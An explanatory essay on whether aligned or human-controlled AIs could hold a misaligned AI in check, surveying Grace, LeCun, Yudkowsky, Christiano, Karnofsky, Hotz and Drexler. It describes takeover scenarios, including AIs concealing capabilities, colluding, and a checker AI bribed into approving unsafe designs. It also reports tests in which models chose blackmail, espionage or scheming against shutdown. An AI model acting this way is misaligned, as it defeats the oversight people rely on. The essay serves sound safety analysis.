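# Will aligned or human-controlled AI offset the advantages of a misaligned AI?

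## What it would mean for other AIs to hold a misaligned AI in check

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. Arguments for the risk often describe a single AI with harmful goals that outwits humanity. A common reply is that people would have other AIs to help them. Companies, governments and private citizens would by then be running many AIs, which could spot the dangerous one, shut it out or fight it. States balance one another in roughly this way, and police forces restrain criminals. Whether the same would work with AI depends a good deal on what the other AIs are like.

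### Which AIs could act as defenders

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An aligned AI has goals that lead it to do what people want or what is good for them. A human-controlled AI is one that people can direct, correct and switch off, whatever its own goals are. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

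An AI can be aligned or controlled without being both. It might have good goals but be impossible to switch off. Or it might have goals its users would hate, but do as they ask because they watch it closely and can shut it down.

An AI that people control in this way could still guard against a misaligned one. Suppose a bank runs an AI that watches its network for intruders. The bank needs the AI to find break-ins, report them truthfully and stop when told to, but doesn't need it to care about humanity. So AIs that aren't aligned could also serve as defenders, and someone who thinks nobody knows how to give a machine good values can still hope that machines will guard against other machines. That person does have to believe that people will keep control of the defending AI under pressure, including when it could gain something by letting an intruder in.

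### Katja Grace's case, put together from its parts

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the standard argument for existential risk. As she states the argument, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad as extinction, and the systems will be able to take control. She doesn't claim outright that aligned AIs would balance a misaligned one, but a reader can assemble that claim from passages she wrote for other purposes.

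She thinks people should compare a future AI with a human who has the latest AI tools, rather than with an unaided human. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. She concludes only that the gap may be smaller, which would make any loss of control slower and easier to stop. She also grants that agents would keep an advantage over people with tools in fast-changing strategic situations. A struggle with a rogue AI would be such a situation, so people with tools may be too slow, in which case the defenders would have to be agents too.

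When both sides of a contest get better, the result may not change much. Grace imagines a world where "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and everything stays as it was, and where much better advertising soon meets much better resistance to advertising. She still lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of headroom, meaning that performance can go far above human level. An AI could probably beat humans at these tasks. The stalemate appears only if the other side keeps investing and wins back what it lost, so a defendant whose lawyer had no AI would lose.

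She also points out that the usual argument leaves out how much AI labour there will be and what it will be doing. A group of AIs only slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while a group as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. The labour that matters is the part that goes to seizing power for the AIs themselves. To use invented numbers, if AIs did half of the world's thinking, a tenth of that served their own goals, and a tenth of that tenth went to gaining power, then half a percent of all thinking would go toward a takeover.

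Most of the other 99.5 percent would be doing work like routing traffic or writing advertisements, so the half percent should be compared with only the share that watches for takeovers and resists them. Grace herself describes a hopeful case in which AI labour starts as a tiny fraction of the total and takes several decades to become the majority, giving people long practice at handling its power grabs. A faster rise would give them less time to practise.

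In her last relevant passage, she rewrites the whole risk argument with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that it still seems to hold, although few people expect corporations to end the world. Corporations are powerful, they seek more power, and their goals don't match human goals very well, yet other organized groups mostly limit the trouble they cause. Similarly, even quite evil people usually behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She suspects that incentives would still restrain more capable creatures, such as advanced AIs, but for a narrower range of goals.

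In 2024, Grace and two colleagues stated several of these points more directly in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page on the wiki of her research group, AI Impacts. They compare advanced AI with humans who have state-of-the-art technology, "including other AI systems, agentic or non-agentic". The 2022 post mainly discussed tools, whereas this comparison includes AIs that act on goals. The page also treats the dispute as one about quantities, such as how much badly motivated AI there is, how much smarter it is than others, and how few resources it needs to cause destruction. It warns that even if developers learned to give AIs good goals, different parties could still build AIs with different goals, and safer systems might well be more expensive or less popular.

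Grace still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. This was her guess in 2022, before she had reviewed other people's arguments. By "superhuman" she meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is well short of superintelligence.

### The reply from Jenner and Treutlein

The main rebuttal starts from that definition. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that an AI slightly better than one person might not be a great threat to everybody. But they worry that people will keep building more capable systems to achieve very hard goals, such as ending all disease, until some system is able to disempower humanity.

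Competition makes this worse, in their view. If one party uses an AI to place election advertisements, the other party must beat an opponent that has that AI, which is harder and calls for a stronger AI. The same goes for Grace's duelling lawyers. They may cancel each other out in court, but both end up much more capable than they started, and so does any AI that might turn on its owners.

Their reply on headroom is that AI will be better at taking over the world than people are at defending against it. They expected most readers to agree and gave no argument, though this is the point that matters most for containment. They gave more of an argument about corporations. A corporation consists of a fairly small number of humans who only partly share its aims and lose a lot through poor coordination, so it has no clear way of becoming stronger than humanity. AI systems might not have those limits.

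A commenter on the post then argued for containment more strongly than Grace had. The commenter said that some AI could no doubt take over the world of 2022, but that takeover gets harder as people get better at controlling AI and enlist some AIs to restrain others. The commenter also said the reasoning in the reply would imply that a single soldier should at some point have become able to conquer the world, since weapons keep improving. But no soldier can, and even a coup requires persuading a large part of an army.

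One of the two authors conceded that the reply had not dealt with this well, and offered other reasons for concern. A very fast jump in capability would leave no time for AIs to become integrated into human institutions. AI would also probably improve faster than people improve at managing it, so people would have to rely on AI helpers, which nobody yet knew how to supervise well enough. And even if AIs never rebelled, people could go on owning the economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they want from it. A balance between rival AIs gives no protection against that slower outcome, because there is no attack to repel.

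### LeCun's good AI and bad AI

The best-known advocate of containment is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. His first version of the idea appeared in a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. In a passage he marked as not really serious, LeCun proposed answering a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because the general AI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser did not dispute the proposal but objected to the word "malevolent", since the people LeCun was mocking feared harm as a side effect of an AI pursuing some other goal.

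LeCun defended the idea seriously in an interview with TIME on January 26, 2024. He argued for releasing AI openly so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind", after which "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if an AI behaves badly, by design or by accident, smarter good AIs will take it down, as police or armies would. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons, which is true but does little to show that the good side would win.

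The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, has a fuller version of this argument. LeCun says that superintelligence will not arrive as a single event, and that many groups will improve their systems bit by bit, with some succeeding in making them safe. He adds that news of a breakthrough spreads quickly, as with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which others reproduced within three months. In his example of how a defence might work, a hostile government's persuasion AI would never reach its human targets, because it would have to get past each person's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam.

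Quick copying is decent evidence that no developer will stay far ahead for long, but it is no evidence that the copies will be loyal. If everyone copies the same design, the defending AIs may have the same faults as the attacker. LeCun answers that people will build AIs to obey, with guardrails written into their objectives. But he told Fridman in the same conversation that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not controllable. The obedient AIs he had in mind to police others would use a different design, which still needed years of research.

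Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had challenged this point the year before in *Munk AI debate* (2023), a commentary on a public debate in which LeCun took part. He wrote that good people cannot use powerful good AIs to stop bad ones if no powerful good AIs exist, and that none may exist if nobody has solved the alignment problem. A month earlier, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he had concluded that LeCun's proposed design would probably produce AIs with callous disregard for people. He feared that researchers would discover, and perhaps publish, how to build uncaring AIs before anyone knew how to build friendly ones that would fight on the human side. Relying on human-controlled AIs instead does not avoid the objection, because Byrnes thinks the design secures neither obedience nor kindness.

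In July 2024, Yoshua Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee the AI's good behaviour. He was replying to the claim that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. LeCun's phrase "my good AI" is ambiguous on this point, because it can mean an AI that is good or an AI that belongs to a good person. Bengio added that even if most AIs were good, they might still lose to a few rogue ones, which could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as a lethal first strike.

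### Three conditions

LeCun's AI police must be at least as powerful as the misaligned AI, so the hope depends on no AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others even if they unite. Byrnes's objection adds that enough of the other AIs must reliably serve people, either because they are aligned or because people control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, think neither condition will hold. Bengio's point about first strikes means that defence must also hold against an attacker of similar strength. Whether it can depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defence when both sides have similar resources.

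Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. If loyal AIs vastly outnumber a misaligned one, they can hold it in check even if a few other AIs side with it or attack is somewhat easier than defence. But a large enough weakness in any one area can still defeat them. Suppose a misaligned AI tries to copy itself onto the computers of a large cloud company guarded by fifty AIs. If the intruder is far more capable than all the guards together, it gets in by a method none of them recognizes. If the guards are as capable as the intruder but most of them share its goals, they see the break-in and report that all is well. And if all fifty are capable and loyal, but the intruder needs only one security flaw while they must find and fix ten thousand, it may get in before they finish.

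## Whether one AI could get far enough ahead to win alone

The term decisive strategic advantage comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought that whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain such an advantage depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead over the next one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a few days and the runner-up is a few months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

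He also gave a reason why takeoff might be fast. In his account, an AI improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by how hard further improvement is. At first people supply the effort, but past some point the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Growth then speeds up unless the remaining problems get harder at least as quickly as the effort grows.

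### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every T months. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
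| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A follower that stays exactly three months behind can therefore still go from nearly matching the leader to having an eighth of its capability. LeCun was reassured that others reproduced AlphaGo within three months, but how reassuring that is depends on how much the leader improves in that time.

Even a factor of eight may not be decisive, because the leader has to beat all the others combined. If ten followers are each three months behind and capability doubles monthly, each has an eighth of the leader's capability, and together they have 1.25 times as much as the leader. The leader would outweigh them only if capability doubled in less than about 27 days. This calculation assumes that capabilities add up, which they often don't. Ten average chess players who consult each other still lose to a grandmaster. The lag can also shrink through published papers,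 departing employees and theft, or grow if the leader stops publishing or an AI sabotages its rivals.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden win

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. The first few explain, without relying on doubling times, why he thinks other AIs or people would have no time to respond. He starts with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which went past all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and did not slow down on reaching human level. He thinks more general AI will not stop at human level either, and that nothing guarantees it will pass that level slowly enough for people to react.

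He then argues that a capable enough AI could start from very little. In his example, an AI with internet access orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades or bribes someone to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. If that is possible, defenders could lose even if they owned nearly all the world's computers, factories and weapons, because the attacker would not need to own them. To stop the attack, they would have to notice the preparations, which might look like an ordinary order for laboratory supplies.

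His third point is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems, but a bad enough mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Containment has the same problem, because police forces and security teams improve by studying the attacks they failed to stop, and here they could not fail even once.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic sets Sable to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable escapes, builds up its resources and eventually causes a global pandemic in several waves. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book gives Sable some abilities that the most powerful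 models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. One is reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that realistic, though they think it is hard to predict whether a single AI would dominate. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the expansion. In a faster version, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could have become superintelligent almost at once. They find the faster version entirely plausible and compare it with August 6, 1945, when the world woke up to news of the atomic bomb.

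The atomic bomb is a good example of a sudden technological leap but a weaker example of a decisive lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world, partly because it chose not to try. A misaligned AI might choose differently. The United States also had few bombs at first and could not use them to make itself smarter.

### Hanson and Christiano on what comes first

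Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against this picture in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thinks a capable mind is made up of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that progress comes from many small inventions at many organizations. A project working alone would have to match the inventions of the whole outside world, while its competitors could get most of those by trading and copying. Farming and industry both made economies grow far faster, and early adopters did well, but no single farm or factory outgrew everyone else.

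Hanson's argument doesn't depend on slow growth. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy that is run by software copies of human brains and doubles roughly every month. At that rate, a three-month lead would be an eightfold advantage. But if firms also trade and copy at machine speed, lags might shrink to a few days, and a three-day lead would be an advantage of only about 7 percent.

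This depends on the leader selling or leaking its best tools. A developer whose AI speeds up research may gain more by keeping it to itself. Hanson's view of minds has also held up less well than his view of industries. One general method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has produced systems with a wide range of skills, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But this took a large industry, and several companies have done it at about the same time.

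Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's alignment team, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, but he disputes that such AIs would appear in a world otherwise much like today's. He argues that before any AI can easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

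Yudkowsky often imagines that the weaker AIs hide what they can do. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training will select strongly against any AI that holds back. He also sees no special threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects AIs to do AI research much as people do, to get better at it gradually, and to make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment, before self-improvement becomes extremely fast.

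The weaker AIs would also consume what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. One can think of this as easy openings, such as unpatched software, badly guarded computers and profitable trades that nobody has noticed. An AI that arrives in 2022 with superhuman hacking skills finds millions of these. If it arrives after companies have spent two years using slightly weaker AIs to look for the same openings, it has to compete for each one.

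The argument is stronger on the order of events than on their timing, and Christiano concedes much about timing. He thinks AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes months. He also sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup", in which AIs permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He guesses that AI will go from being involved only in research to controlling everything in less than a year.

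Power grids, hospitals and armies don't usually replace their systems in a few months. If takeoff lasts only that long, the slightly weaker AIs may not have closed many of the openings a stronger AI could exploit outside the companies that built them. These earlier AIs also help only if they serve people, and Christiano himself says they will either advance research or kill everyone.

### Whether someone should try to get ahead on purpose

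If a misaligned AI could get a decisive lead, perhaps a well-meaning developer could get one first and use it to end the danger. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, meaning a large action by the first group with powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. He thinks it is necessary because other groups will soon catch up. One careful developer doesn't help much if a careless one finishes six months later, and he expected five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

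His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He argues that no weaker act would work. An AI too weak to be dangerous might help people argue better online, but it would not stop another laboratory from continuing. Any AI strong enough to stop every laboratory would be strong enough to kill everyone if misaligned. On this view, a balance among many AIs is at best a delay, because the AIs guarding against misaligned ones would have to keep winning as new and stronger AIs appeared.

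Christiano thinks the idea of a single decisive action is misguided. He argues that aligned AIs can lower the risk without one, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit. He also points out that a developer with enough power to shut down everyone's computers could impose a new world order, and governments would correctly see that developer as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. Using ordinary means to persuade governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

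Some of those obstacles would also hinder a misaligned AI, since governments would resist it at least as hard if they saw it coming. But unlike a company, it could copy itself and would not have to keep thousands of employees from talking.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in a 2022 post that intending a pivotal act does harm even before anyone can carry one out. A laboratory that plans to force everyone else to stop gives rivals and governments good reason to distrust it and to race to avoid being stopped. Critch also denied that, if someone must control dangerous hardware worldwide, one laboratory must do it alone. A developer could instead show the outside world the danger and leave enforcement to institutions with a recognized right to use force. Yudkowsky would answer that those institutions won't act in time. Much of this disagreement is therefore about governments, but the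 two sides also disagree about AI, because a pivotal act requires the kind of lead that Hanson and Christiano doubt anyone will get.

### Leads and automated research in 2026

By public measures, the top developers were close together in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

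Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail proprietary ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out, so the lag shows no clear trend. The lag is longer in computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model only matched the scores that the best closed models had reached more than half a year earlier.

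These figures support LeCun's claim that others catch up quickly, but if progress speeds up, an open-weight model could stay the same number of days behind and still fall further behind in ability. Between August and October, the evaluation group METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that most of the METR team concluded that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025 (1.9 times as fast in the main benchmark analysis). At that rate, models improve as much in 93 days as they used to in nearly six months.

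The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

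Public comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one counts its unreleased models. A misaligned AI might well first appear as one of these unreleased models. The AIs available to most outside defenders would then trail it by more than any published lag, and nobody outside the laboratory could calculate how much more. Rival developers also have unreleased models, which would narrow the gap if those developers learned of the problem in time.

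The speed of a later takeoff depends heavily on how much AI research AIs can do by themselves. OpenAI published its own measurements of this on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to a summary by The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

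Agents' success varied a lot with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI staff also complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

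Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads OpenAI's data as evidence against a near-term takeoff. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best AIs of September would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the task length for real research inside OpenAI, which would be about twelve minutes. Anthropic has published less detail, so his critique uses little of its data and can't rule out that one company is well ahead of the others in automating its research.

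So far the evidence fits Christiano's order of events better than a sudden leap. AIs first helped researchers in small ways, then with longer pieces of work. Christiano also predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may be getting close to that doubling, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so the estimate doesn't show whether alignment research is keeping up.

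None of this gives a value for T in the formula, because benchmark points don't convert into power. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a speedup there doesn't mean that it is pulling away from OpenAI or Google. But if all three speed up together, a gap of the same number of days can represent more progress. Small leads in 2026 are good evidence that no AI has a decisive advantage now, but much weaker evidence about a period in which AIs do most of the research and the doubling time might fall to a month.

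A close race would not by itself keep people safe. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a takeover doesn't require any AI to be far ahead. Several AIs could take over by working together, or without any agreement if each took some power for itself and people lost control to all of them combined. If ten companies run equally capable AIs and eight of those AIs would rather not answer to people, the other two are outnumbered four to one even though no AI has a lead.

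## Whether the other AIs would take humanity's side

If AIs could take over together without any of them being far ahead, the number of AIs matters. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many there will be in a 2022 essay arguing that AIs could defeat humanity even if each was only about as capable as a person.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can then use the same computing power to run many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI arrives around 2036. He calculated that its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

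The number of copies is the computation used in training divided by the computation one copy uses in a year. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and a copy uses 10^14 operations per second, one copy needs about 3.15 × 10^21 operations a year, because a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The training computation would then run about 317 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 100 times as much, perhaps because it thinks at length before acting, there would be about 3 million. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, possibly into the billions, as the copies earned money to rent more computers and found ways to run more efficiently.

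He also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, creating a balance of power. He answered that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The relevant comparison is then between the number and resources of all AIs and those of humans. Ten rival companies with 30 million copies each are evenly matched only as long as the copies work for the companies.

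Karnofsky expected hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while waiting for an opportunity, much as people do before a revolution. A defending AI's good record would therefore reveal little about what it would do in a crisis. He also did not think building fewer AIs would clearly help, because an AI that escaped could then copy itself with little competition for computers.

The essay assumes that the AIs unite. When a reader asked about this, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs would share many goals, or would coordinate more easily with each other than with people, if developers built them all in very similar ways.

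### Shared flaws

Correlated misalignment means that many AIs have the same unwanted goals or flaws because developers built them in similar ways. In a hypothetical group of ten AIs, each has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, six or more are misaligned in about 0.6 percent of cases. If the AIs either all share a flaw that misaligns them or all lack it, all ten are misaligned in 20 percent of cases. The average number of misaligned AIs is two either way, but a misaligned majority is about 31 times as likely when misalignment is correlated.

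Real AIs would probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes all ten misaligned, and otherwise each AI has an independent chance of about 11 percent of being misaligned, which keeps the average at two misaligned AIs. The chance of a misaligned majority is then about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Making each AI a little more reliable on its own would hardly change that figure.

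Developers train similar networks on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 major models from several developers in simulated workplaces. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's account, in which models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic took the consistency across developers as a sign that the problem was not specific to one company's approach. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

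The models may also have behaved alike because they all faced the same kind of test. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found earlier results about models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, the rate of scheming fell to almost zero.

AIs that share a flaw also aren't necessarily on the same side. If ten AIs each want to control as many computers as possible, they are competing with each other and would need some reason to work together.

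### Deals that leave people out

Points 34 and 35 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list give such a reason. Point 34 concerns a multipolar world, one with several powerful AIs or AI owners, none of which dominates. Yudkowsky imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences that all want different things. Fighting would waste a lot, so each superintelligence would gain from an agreement with the others. But an agreement is worth little unless its members can tell whether the others will keep it. Superintelligences might be able to tell by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably. He concludes that the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

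Point 35 applies this to the plan of having one AI check another. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and people have its designs checked by a second AI that secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, so it doesn't need to know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the designs, and people see two independent AIs agreeing that the designs are safe.

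The checker's choice depends on what it would gain from honesty. Let the whole universe be worth 1 to it, let p be the probability that the takeover succeeds, and let r be the value of the reward people give it for reporting the trick. If a failed takeover brings it nothing, the deal is worth p/2, so the checker prefers the deal when p/2 is greater than r. Even with a 10 percent chance of success, people would have to offer it something worth more than a twentieth of the universe. Making a large enough offer looks hopeless if the checker always wants more paperclips. But if a modest, secure reward would give it most of what it wants, honesty could easily be the better choice. An AI with no goals beyond the checking task would have no use for the bribe.

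One commenter in a later discussion objected that AIs wanting the whole universe are natural enemies, since whatever one gets the others lose. Another replied that this leaves out the possibility that people switch them all off. Two such AIs would both prefer an even chance of winning to a certain loss, so they could gain by working together against people first and settling their own dispute later.

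Yudkowsky says that AIs of human-level intelligence could not verify commitments in this way. The argument is therefore about much more capable AIs, and weaker ones might still restrain each other for a while.

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a thousand AIs are no help if they all care about slightly different strange things. They allow that if developers could make one AI in ten good, people might get a tenth of the universe, because the good AIs could bargain for them. This follows from their view of deals, since AIs that can make binding agreements could make them with aligned AIs too. But they don't believe anyone is close to succeeding one time in ten.

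In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if AIs needed laws and property rights among themselves, those laws wouldn't have to protect humans. An AI could take from humans without losing other AIs' trust, just as a person who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. Two AIs could also inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, whereas people could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws put mice in charge. It is a safe guess that the people in that city would take over, though nobody can say when.

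Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, is more hopeful about property. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he discusses giving AIs property rights. An AI that owns something has a stake in a system that protects owners, so it might not want to set a precedent by robbing people. Whether it would see robbing people as a precedent depends on whether AIs and people remain part of the same system. Unlike the mice in the imaginary city, who never traded with anybody, people would start out owning nearly everything and would be the AIs' customers. That advantage would shrink if AIs came to trade mostly with each other.

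### Hotz against Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, thinks superintelligences would fight each other. He debated Yudkowsky in August 2023.

Yudkowsky compared people to planets and some AIs to moons that can help them. He said other AIs will be suns that work together against people, and that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz then asked why the sides would be humans against machines, since humans fight wars against other humans. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky said that sufficiently smart minds would fight only if one could exterminate the other, because otherwise they would find an agreement that spared both the losses of fighting.

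Hotz and Yudkowsky came closest to the source of their disagreement when they discussed the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Hotz believes that superintelligences would be stuck with this result too. Yudkowsky expects them to find a way to cooperate, because they would be smart and have a great deal to gain.

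Researchers have shown that certain simple programs can read each other's code and cooperate once each proves that the other will do the same. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz wrote that he was 99 percent sure this is impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. He expects AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can prove much about, and he adds that a negotiator would not want to hand over its source code. It would also be hard to verify that the code an AI shows is the code it runs. Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences would stay so opaque, since they could redesign themselves or each other.

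Hotz makes a good case that AIs couldn't prove to each other that they will cooperate, but they might not need to. Companies form price-fixing cartels without such proof, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats. Hotz's argument is about a game played once, while AIs running in the same economy would deal with each other millions of times.

Hotz's alternative isn't very comforting either. He described AIs in endless conflict over resources and thought they would go after easier targets, such as Jupiter, before him. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would deal with people early on because people can build rival AIs. Even if Hotz is right that AIs would fight, they might fight on Earth, and the winner would have no obligation to people.

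### Drexler's proposal to prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can avoid much of this problem through design. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services," in which people would get superintelligent abilities from many systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. One of the services would be developing new services. On this view, nobody needs to build a single mind with its own long-range plans, so there may be no dominant agent to contain.

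AI companies have since partly moved the other way. They sell agents that pursue a goal for hours, because customers would rather hand over a whole project than manage many services. Drexler responds in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) by proposing to split large projects into stages. Competing AIs would propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other competing AIs. Specialized agents would then carry out the steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people.

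All these AIs might collude against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. Drexler's 2019 report lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| the scheme survives some refusals | one refusal ruins it |
| the AIs have similar histories and goals | they differ, and some have opposing goals |
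| any AI can communicate with any other | information flows through a few limited channels |
| the AIs meet repeatedly and see what the others did | each makes a single decision and sees little else |
| all of them know these circumstances | they lack shared knowledge of the situation |

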